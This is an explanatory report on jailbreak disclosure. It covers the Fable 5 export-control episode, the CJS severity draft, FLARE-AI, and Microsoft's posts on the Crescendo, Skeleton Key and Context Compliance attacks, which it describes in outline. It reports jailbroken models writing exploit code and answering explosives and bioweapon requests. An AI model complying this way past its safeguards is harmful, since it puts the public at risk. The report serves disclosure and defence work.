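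A less innocent reason may be that companies fear being sued. In the United States, people can sue a company for negligence if its failure to take reasonable care harmed them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warned that fear of such suits could discourage AI companies from investigating or documenting risks, because the record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". The abstract of a law article, posted on the American Law Institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, makes the same prediction about disclosing risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that developers have a perverse incentive to leave jailbreak reports unacknowledged.

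Their evidence that companies worry about liability is OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill that would limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI later backed away from the bill. The testimony shows that the company cares about lawsuits, as any large company would, but not that anyone there ignores emails because of them. The 2024 article is also a general warning and does not accuse any company of acting this way.

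Ignoring a report would also be poor legal protection, because the reporter's copy of the email is still evidence that the company was warned. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. A plaintiff's lawyer could point to CISA's advice to reply within a few business days and ask why the company didn't. Van der Merwe and colleagues also argue that misuse is already easier to call foreseeable because experts and the companies themselves have warned about it.

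Investigating a report internally is riskier for the company than acknowledging it, because an investigation creates new evidence. If staff reproduce a jailbreak, rate it as severe and then wait four months to fix it, their notes could be very damaging in court. Fear of liability is therefore a more plausible reason for not investigating a report than for not sending a two-line acknowledgement. Van der Merwe and colleagues propose changing the incentive, for example by requiring companies to document risks or letting them use the documents as evidence that they took care.

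### Saying nothing in public

Publishing a jailbreak before there is a fix can be more dangerous than publishing a software flaw, because an attacker may only need to copy and paste it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree. They think a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post on social media, and the secrecy terms they propose would still cover full prompts and harmful answers.

A company can withhold the method and still say that it received a report, reproduced the result and is working on a fix. This would confirm to attackers that some method works without telling them what it is. Transluce draws this distinction in its policy. It may withhold details that would help someone make a weapon, but it generally publishes a security vulnerability within 60 days of telling the developer. In the Ben-Gurion case there was even less to protect, since the main idea was already on Reddit.

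Publishing a jailbreak for a hosted chatbot is normally no longer dangerous once the company has fixed it, so the danger cannot justify keeping it secret permanently. Openly released models are an exception, because a method that works on downloaded copies may be worth withholding for years.

Sometimes a company has nothing to say because it hasn't checked the claim yet. The security company Akamai points out that when people publish unverified flaws without telling the vendor, the vendor's press staff have to write statements in a hurry while engineers rush to investigate. "We are looking into it" is an honest answer at that stage, but it is less satisfactory if the company is still saying it a month later.

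Lawyers can also make public statements vaguer. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that plaintiffs may treat a company's aspirational language as a self-imposed duty that it failed to meet. By that reasoning, a spokesperson is safer promising to keep improving than promising a fix by a set date. However, the site advises companies to make realistic commitments and carry them out, not to avoid making any.

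Another possible reason is embarrassment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testers, so admitting that someone found a universal jailbreak would hurt them. No company has given this reason, though companies would be unlikely to admit it. The best evidence for it is Anthropic's agreement for its jailbreak bounty, which forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without consent. Safety is a weaker reason for secrecy after a fix than before one, but it may still be part of the explanation, because a jailbreak that Anthropic has blocked could work on another company's model.

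The critics have interests of their own. Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks, so he could benefit from the paid, year-round programmes that he and Gleave want. The work of Gleave's testing organisation, FAR.AI, looks more valuable if companies cannot be trusted to grade themselves, though Gleave also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developers he criticises. None of this makes their inference wrong, but it is a good reason to give more weight to the contract terms they quote than to their view of the companies' motives.

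Concern for its reputation can also give a company reason to discuss jailbreaks publicly. The US government cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak. Anthropic then opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks that requires no secrecy agreement and allows coordinated publication. Its biology programme remains private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. If they are right, a company gains most from silence when few people know about a jailbreak, and has much more reason to talk once it is in the news.

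## What has been done to create shared channels and severity scales for jailbreaks?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after the US government learned of a jailbreak and restricted who could use the model. By early July, Anthropic had opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks and drafted a severity scale with several other companies. A group of academics launched a shared reporting system at about the same time.

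### Why Fable 5 went offline

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, and released Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards, to everyone. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block anything that looks harmful. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give any customer abilities that Anthropic meant to keep for vetted partners.

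Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). CyberScoop describes Amazon's document as a threat intelligence report that alarmed the Trump administration.

On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

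Anthropic responded the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

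This reply was much more useful than a link to an old blog post because it described the reported technique and gave reasons for considering it minor. But it omitted the exploit code, which Anthropic did not mention until 30 June, although it had already reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the directive.

The government took the jailbreak far more seriously. Officials called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials accused Anthropic of "recklessness", that Amazon and five other companies found the workaround, and that it opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Amazon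 would not discuss what it had told officials.

Anthropic then ran the tasks in Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic names, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is the best public evidence of how serious the jailbreak was, and it favours Anthropic. But Anthropic had the most to lose from a different result, and outsiders can't easily repeat the tests without Amazon's report. The tests also cover only what the researchers got out of Fable 5. The same jailbreak might have produced something worse on a harder target, which may be what worried the government.

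More than 100 cybersecurity leaders sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter urging the administration to reverse the restrictions, according to *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*. One of them, Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, argued that there had been no jailbreak, because defenders should be able to ask an AI system to find and fix bugs.

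### What changed before it came back

The export controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June. Fable 5's users regained access on 1 July, after 19 days. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*.

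Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The 99% figure is weak evidence of how often the classifier would block a reworded version of the technique. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement covers the safeguards as a whole and doesn't establish whether Amazon's finding was minor.

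Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's open channel

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want other developers to copy Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement. The terms also let submitters report it to other affected companies and allow coordinated publication. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions.

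These terms are close to ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure and much freer than those of Anthropic's biology bounty. How free they are in practice depends a lot on how long Anthropic can take to agree a publication date. The lack of payment will put off some skilled people, but it avoids disputes over duplicates. Anthropic said it was setting up a team to monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock, which should help keep reports from sitting unread.

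A reporter also needs to know what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic divides cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, which includes writing exploits and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. Security professionals do this work legitimately, but Anthropic intends to block it until it can better identify who is asking.
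- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests and block a large fraction as a "safety margin".
- **Benign use**, such as debugging, which the classifiers block only by mistake.

The safety margin means that safeguards also block some requests that aren't dangerous, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic puts the Amazon jailbreak in this category and describes what it unlocked as routine defensive work.

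The exploit code fits this description less well. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that other models can write, although it does make that distinction for finding vulnerabilities. On a strict reading, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do one thing its safeguards were supposed to prevent, even if an attacker could have got the same code elsewhere.

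### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the June dispute on the lack of an agreed standard for companies to decide which jailbreaks were most urgent and for governments to decide when to act. Anthropic is drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber describes it as explicitly modelled on CVSS, the scoring system for ordinary software flaws.

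The draft has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
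- **Breadth** is how many targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks.

If the capability gain is 0, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, then can raise that level but not lower it. For example, the grader might raise it because the jailbreak has no quick remedy, becomes more dangerous when combined with other open findings, or produced a single output that is alarming in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

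In an invented case, a researcher finds, after months of specialist work, a technique that gets a model to look for flaws in the software behind small online shops. The model finds some that scanners and other models miss, across many shops and types of flaw. About half the results are false alarms, so an expert has to sort them, and the technique usually takes several attempts to work. The researcher reports the technique privately.

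| Criterion | While the technique is private | If someone posts it online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Moderate: it finds new flaws, but an expert must sort the results | The same |
| Breadth | High: many shops and types of flaw | The same |
| Ease of weaponization | Fairly low: it needs skill and repeated attempts | Probably the same, unless the post makes it easier to use |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full marks |

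A medium rating seems fair while the technique is private, and posting it could raise the rating. If free scanners could find all the same flaws, the capability gain would be 0 and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even if the technique were widely available online.

Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been severe. Today the same output would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Rating jailbreaks this way is sensible for judging present danger, but a company's jailbreaks could be downgraded because its competitors' models had caught up, even if its own safeguards had not improved.

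The discoverability score gives researchers an incentive to publish jailbreaks if a company responds faster to higher scores. A researcher who has waited months for a reply could speed things up by posting the jailbreak, which would raise its score. Treating a secret technique as less urgent is still reasonable, since fewer attackers have it, but firm deadlines for answering private reports would reduce the incentive to publish.

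The scale also would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5. Amazon's jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0 if, as Anthropic said, it gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models, but it would belong near the top of the scale if it opened up the full abilities of Mythos 5. The two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak could do, and resolving that would require someone they both trust to run the attack.

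### Competing scales

CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to take in new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test variants on models across the industry and rate each jailbreak's severity. It also proposes four criteria. Three overlap with Anthropic's: how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth is "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a longer conversation or an agent's long task.

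Depth would be a useful addition to Anthropic's draft. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a Fable 5 jailbreak for single replies within hours, then extended it within days to longer tasks done by agents. The second version is much more useful to an attacker. Anthropic's draft could capture some of this difference under ease of weaponization, but only if the grader thought to consider it.

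Neither scale has a separate score for how many companies' models a jailbreak affects. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0din, a company that runs an AI bug bounty, describes a scoring system that measures jailbreaks across models, topics and scenarios. Under the CJS draft, a jailbreak that works on one model could get the same score as one that works on several companies' models, though a grader could use discretion to raise the second score.

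By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed its own CVSS-style scale. The scale grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Those criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, so the companies may be converging on one approach. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to launch an AI safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information). If that body took over the scale, companies would have a consistent standard, but the companies being graded would still control how grading works.

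### FLARE-AI and sharing between companies

FLARE-AI, launched on 1 July 2026, lets anyone report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system through one website. The form produces a standardised report that software can read, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The user can then have it sent to developers, government agencies, incident databases, sites that host models, or the university's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC. The recipient can fix the problem or coordinate with everyone else affected.

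FLARE-AI's developers designed it after auditing 12 existing reporting systems. The abstract of *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes researchers who don't know what to report or where, and recipients who rarely share the reports they receive. In 2025, Shayne Longpre, who helped launch FLARE-AI, and a larger group of researchers proposed standard flaw reports, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection for testers, and shared infrastructure to distribute reports. FLARE-AI provides the standard form and the beginnings of the infrastructure, but only companies and legislators can provide the legal protection.

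At launch, the system was a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It did not deliver reports to other companies. Sending a report to CERT/CC partly gets around this, because CERT/CC can contact the company itself.

But CERT/CC can turn down valid reports when its staff are busy, and easier reporting will make them busier. Participants at a July forum on AI and vulnerability discovery warned that higher volumes were already straining every stage from triage to assigning CVE numbers, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026). FLARE-AI's standard format should save time on each report, but whether that offsets the extra reports depends on how many people use it and how good their reports are.

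Developers can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to use it to share data on jailbreaks and ways to block them. This could be quick, and it keeps dangerous details among people who already handle them. But outsiders can't tell how much the companies share, so the two also ask companies to publish how much they use the agreement. No usage figures are known for this agreement, FLARE-AI or Anthropic's cyber channel.

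### The plan for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software flaws. It would accept reports all year, check reporters' identities, and grade each jailbreak against a rubric that all the leading developers helped write. Outside specialists would check whether dangerous-looking answers were accurate. The organisation would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.

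After the embargo, it would pay the reporter a bounty and help them publish. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. A researcher with a biology prompt that worked on every large company's chatbot could send one report instead of working out six sets of rules.

They expect this to take time, so they also suggest steps that companies could take now. One is to publish their rubric and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. This would require few resources and would give people who report jailbreaks a second opinion, which they currently lack.

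Funding is a problem for the larger plan. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating developers to fund the bounties. If their payments rose with severity, developers would have a reason to press for lower grades. A fixed annual contribution would weaken that incentive. The organisation would also need staff, secure computers and specialists, which governments or charities could partly fund. A company could easily benefit without contributing, because it would still have to get warnings about its own models; withholding them would endanger the public.

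A clearing house would also hold working jailbreaks and examples of the harmful answers they produce. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would want this material. The plan includes identity checks and secure storage, and the clearing house could reduce the risk further by deleting full prompts after a fix and keeping only a general description. But some useful reporters will not want to identify themselves, and many jailbreakers already prefer to post on X.

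Under CNAS's government-run alternative, agencies used to keeping secrets would hold the material, but the government would also control what becomes public. Some researchers, especially those outside the United States, may not want to send working attack methods to the National Security Agency. Companies also have reason to hesitate, because one report to the government led to a product being taken offline for more than two weeks.

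The plan doesn't force companies to take part. CERT/CC has some leverage over software companies that ignore it, because it will publish vulnerabilities without their cooperation. A clearing house could not responsibly publish a working jailbreak about chemical weapons, but it could publish the company's name, the severity and the number of days without a fix. That would put pressure on the company without helping an attacker. Readers would need to interpret these figures carefully, since a popular model or a company that encourages reports would probably have more jailbreaks on record.

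The single rubric may be the hardest part to get right, because the CJS criteria suit cyberattacks and do not transfer well to other harms. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability gets 0 for breadth, which is reasonable because engineers can patch that vulnerability. But a jailbreak that gave real help with a single dangerous pathogen should rate very highly, because there is no equivalent patch. Ease of weaponization measures skill with language models, but making a biological weapon also requires laboratory skills and materials.

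The capability rule works even less well for harms to individuals. Suppose a jailbreak gets an image generator to make degrading fake pictures of a real person. Other tools can already do this, so the capability gain would be 0 and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even though the pictures would still harm that person. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention BioTIER as a possible basis for rating biology jailbreaks. A clearing house could keep the same five levels and use separate criteria for each kind of harm, provided specialists in each field agreed on what counts as a "critical" jailbreak.

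## What does a company's security blog post tell the public?

Shared channels and severity scales are still too new for the public to learn much from them about particular jailbreaks, so people who want a developer's own account of a security problem mostly have to read its blog. Companies use these blogs for several purposes, though, and a post that explains an attack well may not help a customer decide whether to switch a product off.

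### Four kinds of post and a short test

A warning about a technique describes a way to attack AI systems and advises developers on how to defend against it. The warning can apply to many companies' products, and a company can publish it before anyone has used the attack. A notice of a fixed flaw describes one vulnerability that the company has repaired. The most formal kind of notice is an advisory. An incident report explains a security incident.

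A statement of position gives the company's view of a dispute or a policy, as Anthropic's did when the US government restricted Fable 5. The feature that Microsoft probably sent to the Guardian is closest to a statement of position.

Readers can put the same questions to any of these posts:

1. Which products does the problem affect?
2. When did the company learn of it, and when did it act?
3. What caused it?
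4. What has the company fixed?
5. What risk remains?
6. What should readers do?
7. Has the company corrected the post where the facts have changed?

Some posts can reasonably leave questions unanswered. A statement about disclosure policy has no root cause to report, and a warning about a jailbreak that still works should leave out the prompt. But missing information, such as the dates left out of Microsoft's advisory for CVE-2026-42895, still limits what readers can do with a post.

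### Microsoft's warnings about jailbreaks

Microsoft has published warnings about at least three jailbreaks that its own researchers found. Crescendo leads a model towards forbidden output over several turns of conversation. Skeleton Key gets a model to stop refusing requests altogether. The Context Compliance Attack exploits AI systems that accept the user's copy of the earlier conversation without checking it.

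Microsoft wrote about Crescendo first, in *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails*. It then published *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* in June 2024 and *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, about the Context Compliance Attack, in March 2025.

| Question | Crescendo | Skeleton Key | Context Compliance Attack |
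|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Not named in the post, which refers readers to a research paper | Seven, from six companies | 18 of the 20 tested |
| Did Microsoft tell other developers first? | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| When? | No dates for the discovery or the fix | Tests in April and May 2024; no date for the fix | No dates for the tests |
| What about Microsoft's own products? | Copilot updated | Copilot updated | Copilot not affected; the Phi-4 model affected |
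| What risk remains? | No figure for attacks that still work | No figure for attacks that still work | Hard to remove completely from open models |
| Main advice | Filters that check the whole conversation | Filters, stricter standing instructions and monitoring | Store the conversation on the company's servers, or sign it so that nobody can alter it |

The Skeleton Key post tells the public a lot about other companies' models. Microsoft names the seven that failed, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Llama 3. It reports that all seven complied fully with requests about subjects such as explosives and biological weapons, adding only a warning, and that GPT-4 mostly resisted.

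Readers learn much less about Microsoft. None of the seven models is Microsoft's own. The company changed the software behind Copilot to "mitigate the impact" of the jailbreak, but it does not report whether Skeleton Key had worked on Copilot or how often it worked after the change. It also does not say which of the other developers had fixed the problem by June. That omission is reasonable, because Microsoft could not speak for them, but someone using Claude 3 Opus that month would have needed a post from Anthropic to know whether the jailbreak still worked.

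In its post on the Context Compliance Attack, Microsoft was more open about its own weaknesses. Its researchers asked each model for ten kinds of forbidden output, and Microsoft reports that its own Phi-4 model produced at least six. Only two models, both older versions of Llama, refused everything.

The post also distinguishes between a model and the product built on it. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced nine of the ten outputs when the researchers tested it, but Microsoft explains that ChatGPT and Copilot are not susceptible because they keep the conversation on their own servers. A company that builds its own chatbot on GPT-4o might not have that protection. A reader who saw only the test result could easily have thought that ChatGPT and Copilot were vulnerable.

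The results are less precise than they look, because the researchers tried each request up to five times and counted the model as jailbroken if any attempt succeeded. A model that complied once in five attempts therefore gets the same score as one that complied every time. The requests also range from bomb-making to a rant full of swearing, so the number of successes is a poor measure of danger. Microsoft gives the number of tasks as 11 but lists ten, and does not explain the difference.

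In its posts on Crescendo and Skeleton Key, Microsoft points out that neither jailbreak exposes other users' data. The statement is accurate and helps readers avoid panic, but, like MSRC's outcome test, it leaves out harm to people outside the system.

Microsoft published the Context Compliance Attack results about two months before the Guardian asked it about the Ben-Gurion jailbreak. It had shown that it could test one jailbreak on 20 models and publish the results, yet it answered the newspaper with a link. One reason may be timing, since a company whose own staff find a jailbreak can finish the tests and repairs before it writes anything. Pride may also play a part, since publishing a jailbreak that Microsoft's own researchers found shows their skill, which answering an outsider's complaint does not. Neither reason would have prevented Microsoft from publishing a proper account a few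 weeks later.

### When the company sells the remedy

Microsoft sells many of the protections it recommends. Against the Skeleton Key jailbreak, it suggests filtering user inputs and model outputs, writing stricter standing instructions for the model, and monitoring for abuse. The only product it names for either kind of filter is its own Azure AI Content Safety, and its example of abuse monitoring is another Azure service. It also recommends more Microsoft security products for detecting jailbreaks and other attacks.

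Microsoft's advice to use its filters may still be sound, since filters are a sensible defence and Microsoft knows its own better than anyone else's. But it doesn't say how many Skeleton Key attempts they stopped, so customers have little basis for deciding whether the filters are worth buying.

The advice on the other two jailbreaks is easier to follow without buying anything. For the Context Compliance Attack, any company that runs a chatbot can store conversations on its own servers. For Crescendo, Microsoft found that existing filters worked much better when they checked the whole conversation, but it does not say by how much.

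Spotlighting is a method of marking outside text so that a model does not mistake it for instructions. Microsoft reports that in its tests, Spotlighting cut the success rate of prompt injections from more than 20% to a level too low to detect. Later attacks on Copilot, such as EchoLeak, are a good reason not to treat that figure as a guarantee. Microsoft does not specify in the post which products used the method, and attackers can try techniques that the company's tests did not include.

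Microsoft also offers PyRIT, a free toolkit for attacking your own AI system, and has added both Skeleton Key and the Context Compliance Attack to it. A customer with some technical staff could use it to compare Microsoft's filters with a competitor's, and the results would be much better evidence than either company's blog.

### An incident report that stayed wrong for six months

The best-documented failure to correct a post involves an email breach, not an AI incident. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, broke into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary. The hackers forged logins using a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to show that a login is genuine.

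Microsoft published posts about the intrusion on 11 and 14 July. On 6 September it published *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), its account of how the hackers got the key. According to the post, a system crashed in April 2021, and the automatic record of the crash, called a crash dump, contained the key. Staff moved the crash dump to a less protected network, and the hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to it. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called this route only the "most probable mechanism". But it presented the key's presence in the crash dump as a finding and announced that its technical investigation had concluded.

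A reader that September would have rated the post highly because it named the affected services, gave a cause and listed the fixes. It also explained a second mistake, which had let a key meant for consumer accounts open business email.

The cause Microsoft gave in its post was unsupported, because the company had never found a crash dump containing the key. The dates here come from *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to investigate major cyber incidents. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, 188 days after publishing it and about four months after telling the board. The report, dated 20 March, criticises Microsoft for the delay and adds that the company corrected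 the post only after repeated questions.

Microsoft could have withdrawn its old explanation in the autumn, before it had a new one. A sentence admitting that it had not found the crash dump would have been enough. Microsoft could say in its defence that it was still investigating and did not want to replace one mistaken explanation with another. It also told the Cyber Safety Review Board that its count of the victims had not changed.

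Lawyers may have been involved in the delay. When the Cyber Safety Review Board asked about the post in writing, Microsoft answered that describing how it was considering updates would disclose "attorney-client privileged information". This is better evidence that lawyers help decide what a company publishes than anything known about unanswered jailbreak reports, though it does not show that legal advice caused the delay.

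The error mattered because customers judge a fix by the cause it addresses. Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, but anyone who believed the September post could conclude that the company had found and fixed the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board was also concerned that nobody had established whether the hackers had taken other keys. Official bodies relied on Microsoft's posts too. The FBI gave victims a copy of one from July, so a mistake on a company's blog can spread well beyond its own readers.

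Microsoft put the correction at the top of the page and left the original below it, so readers can compare the two. But in the correction, Microsoft says the original post had stated that the theft "may have resulted" from a crash dump, which makes the original sound more cautious than it was. Further down, the list of improvements still includes the repair of a timing fault that let the key into crash dumps, although Microsoft explains in the correction that the fault did not do this.

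### The dispute with Nightmare Eclipse

In spring 2026, someone calling themselves Nightmare Eclipse began publishing working attacks on Windows. According to *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026), the first was BlueHammer, published on 2 April, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Defender antivirus software. RedSun, UnDefend, YellowKey, GreenPlasma and MiniPlasma followed by mid-May. All six exploited "zero-days", flaws that became public before Microsoft had a patch. Most let someone with limited access to a computer gain much more control over it. YellowKey got around BitLocker, the encryption meant to protect data on a stolen laptop.

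SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* reports that attackers soon used BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend against real targets. Microsoft disabled the researcher's accounts on GitHub and on its vulnerability reporting portal.

On 27 May, MSRC set out its position in *A shared responsibility* (Microsoft, 2026). It argued that telling the vendor first gives engineers time to protect customers before criminals get working attack code. MSRC wrote that nobody had shared the six flaws with Microsoft and that publishing such code for unpatched flaws was "never justifiable". The attacks that followed BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend strongly support this position. Although criminals might have found the flaws anyway, the researcher had saved them the work of looking.

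One sentence about Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which brings legal cases against cybercriminals, caused the trouble. Microsoft wrote that the unit would keep pursuing attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". The post does not name the researcher or accuse anyone in particular. But the sentence follows a complaint about people who put attack code "into the hands of bad actors", so it was natural to read it as a threat against anyone who publishes such code.

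The researcher Nightmare Eclipse accused Microsoft of ignoring messages, deleting the account used to report bugs, paying nothing for those reports and publishing a defamatory advisory on YellowKey. According to Paganini (2026), in *Microsoft Calls the Zero-Day Dumps Irresponsible. The Researcher Says Microsoft Started It*, the researcher claimed to have proof but did not publish it. In the same message, the researcher promised that on 14 July "your bones are shattered".

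The two sides also disagree about whether Microsoft had any warning. Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, reports that the researcher claims to have sent Microsoft the flaws and attack code before publishing them. TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* mentions such a claim only for BlueHammer. Dated emails would settle this and show whether Microsoft closed the reporting account before or after the first release. An earlier closure would mean the researcher had already lost the normal way to report a flaw, whereas a later one would be a reaction to the publication. As Paganini pointed out that week, neither side had published a full timeline.

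Several security specialists criticised Microsoft without defending the researcher's methods. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft analyst, objected to the company using its law enforcement contacts against people who publish zero-days. SecurityWeek reports that Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Microsoft it had to be "the adult in the room". Others took Microsoft's side. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Dispute with Security Researcher Escalates as Sides Trade Threats* (2026) reports that Barracuda Networks, another security company, called the researcher a "malicious actor driven by a personal grievance".

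Simpson, a lawyer and former prosecutor, was more concerned about everyone else who might report a flaw to Microsoft. He cited a US government survey in which 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action was a reason they might not work with a vendor. His argument is a good one, though people don't always act as they predict in surveys. People who report Copilot flaws also use MSRC's portal, and they could read the post too.

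Microsoft's absolute rule also fits poorly with its own warning of March 2025. Microsoft described the Context Compliance Attack and released a tool that reproduced it on models from several other companies, but the post does not mention telling those companies first. Microsoft may have warned them privately. It could argue that a jailbreak is not a vulnerability under its rules, and that making a chatbot swear does less harm than exposing the contents of a stolen laptop. But then the case against publishing would depend on the likely harm, which is easier to defend than an absolute rule.

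On 1 June Microsoft softened its position in a post on X, saying it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research" but would work with law enforcement when someone broke the law and caused real harm to customers. It also acknowledged that "some interactions have fallen short", according to The Stack. VPN Central's *Microsoft Says It Won’t Pursue Security Researchers After Nightmare-Eclipse Backlash* notes, citing the news site The Record, that the statement did not answer the allegations about the account and the unpaid reports. Nightmare Eclipse suggested that Microsoft had taken legal action, but the published accounts do not confirm this.

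Microsoft issued this clarification in five days, compared with 188 days for the Storm-0558 correction. But in July the May post still contained the sentence about the Digital Crimes Unit, with no note that Microsoft had since narrowed it.

The May post also did little for customers. Microsoft listed the six flaws by nickname but did not say which ones attackers were using, which had patches, or what Windows users should do. Notebookcheck reported at the time that YellowKey, GreenPlasma and MiniPlasma were still unpatched. A statement of position does not have to be an advisory, but an administrator in a hurry would have wanted this information far more than Microsoft's views on disclosure.

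### What happened after the statement

iThome's *Nightmare-Eclipse* reports that Microsoft fixed GreenPlasma and YellowKey in its June updates. Nightmare Eclipse then published another Defender flaw, RoguePlanet. Clubic's *Nightmare Eclipse récidive* (2026) reports that the release promised for 14 July came about half an hour after that month's Windows updates and affected every supported version of Windows. By early September the researcher was also publishing attacks on products from CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast, according to Arghire's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* (2026). Those attacks are hard to see as a protest against Microsoft.

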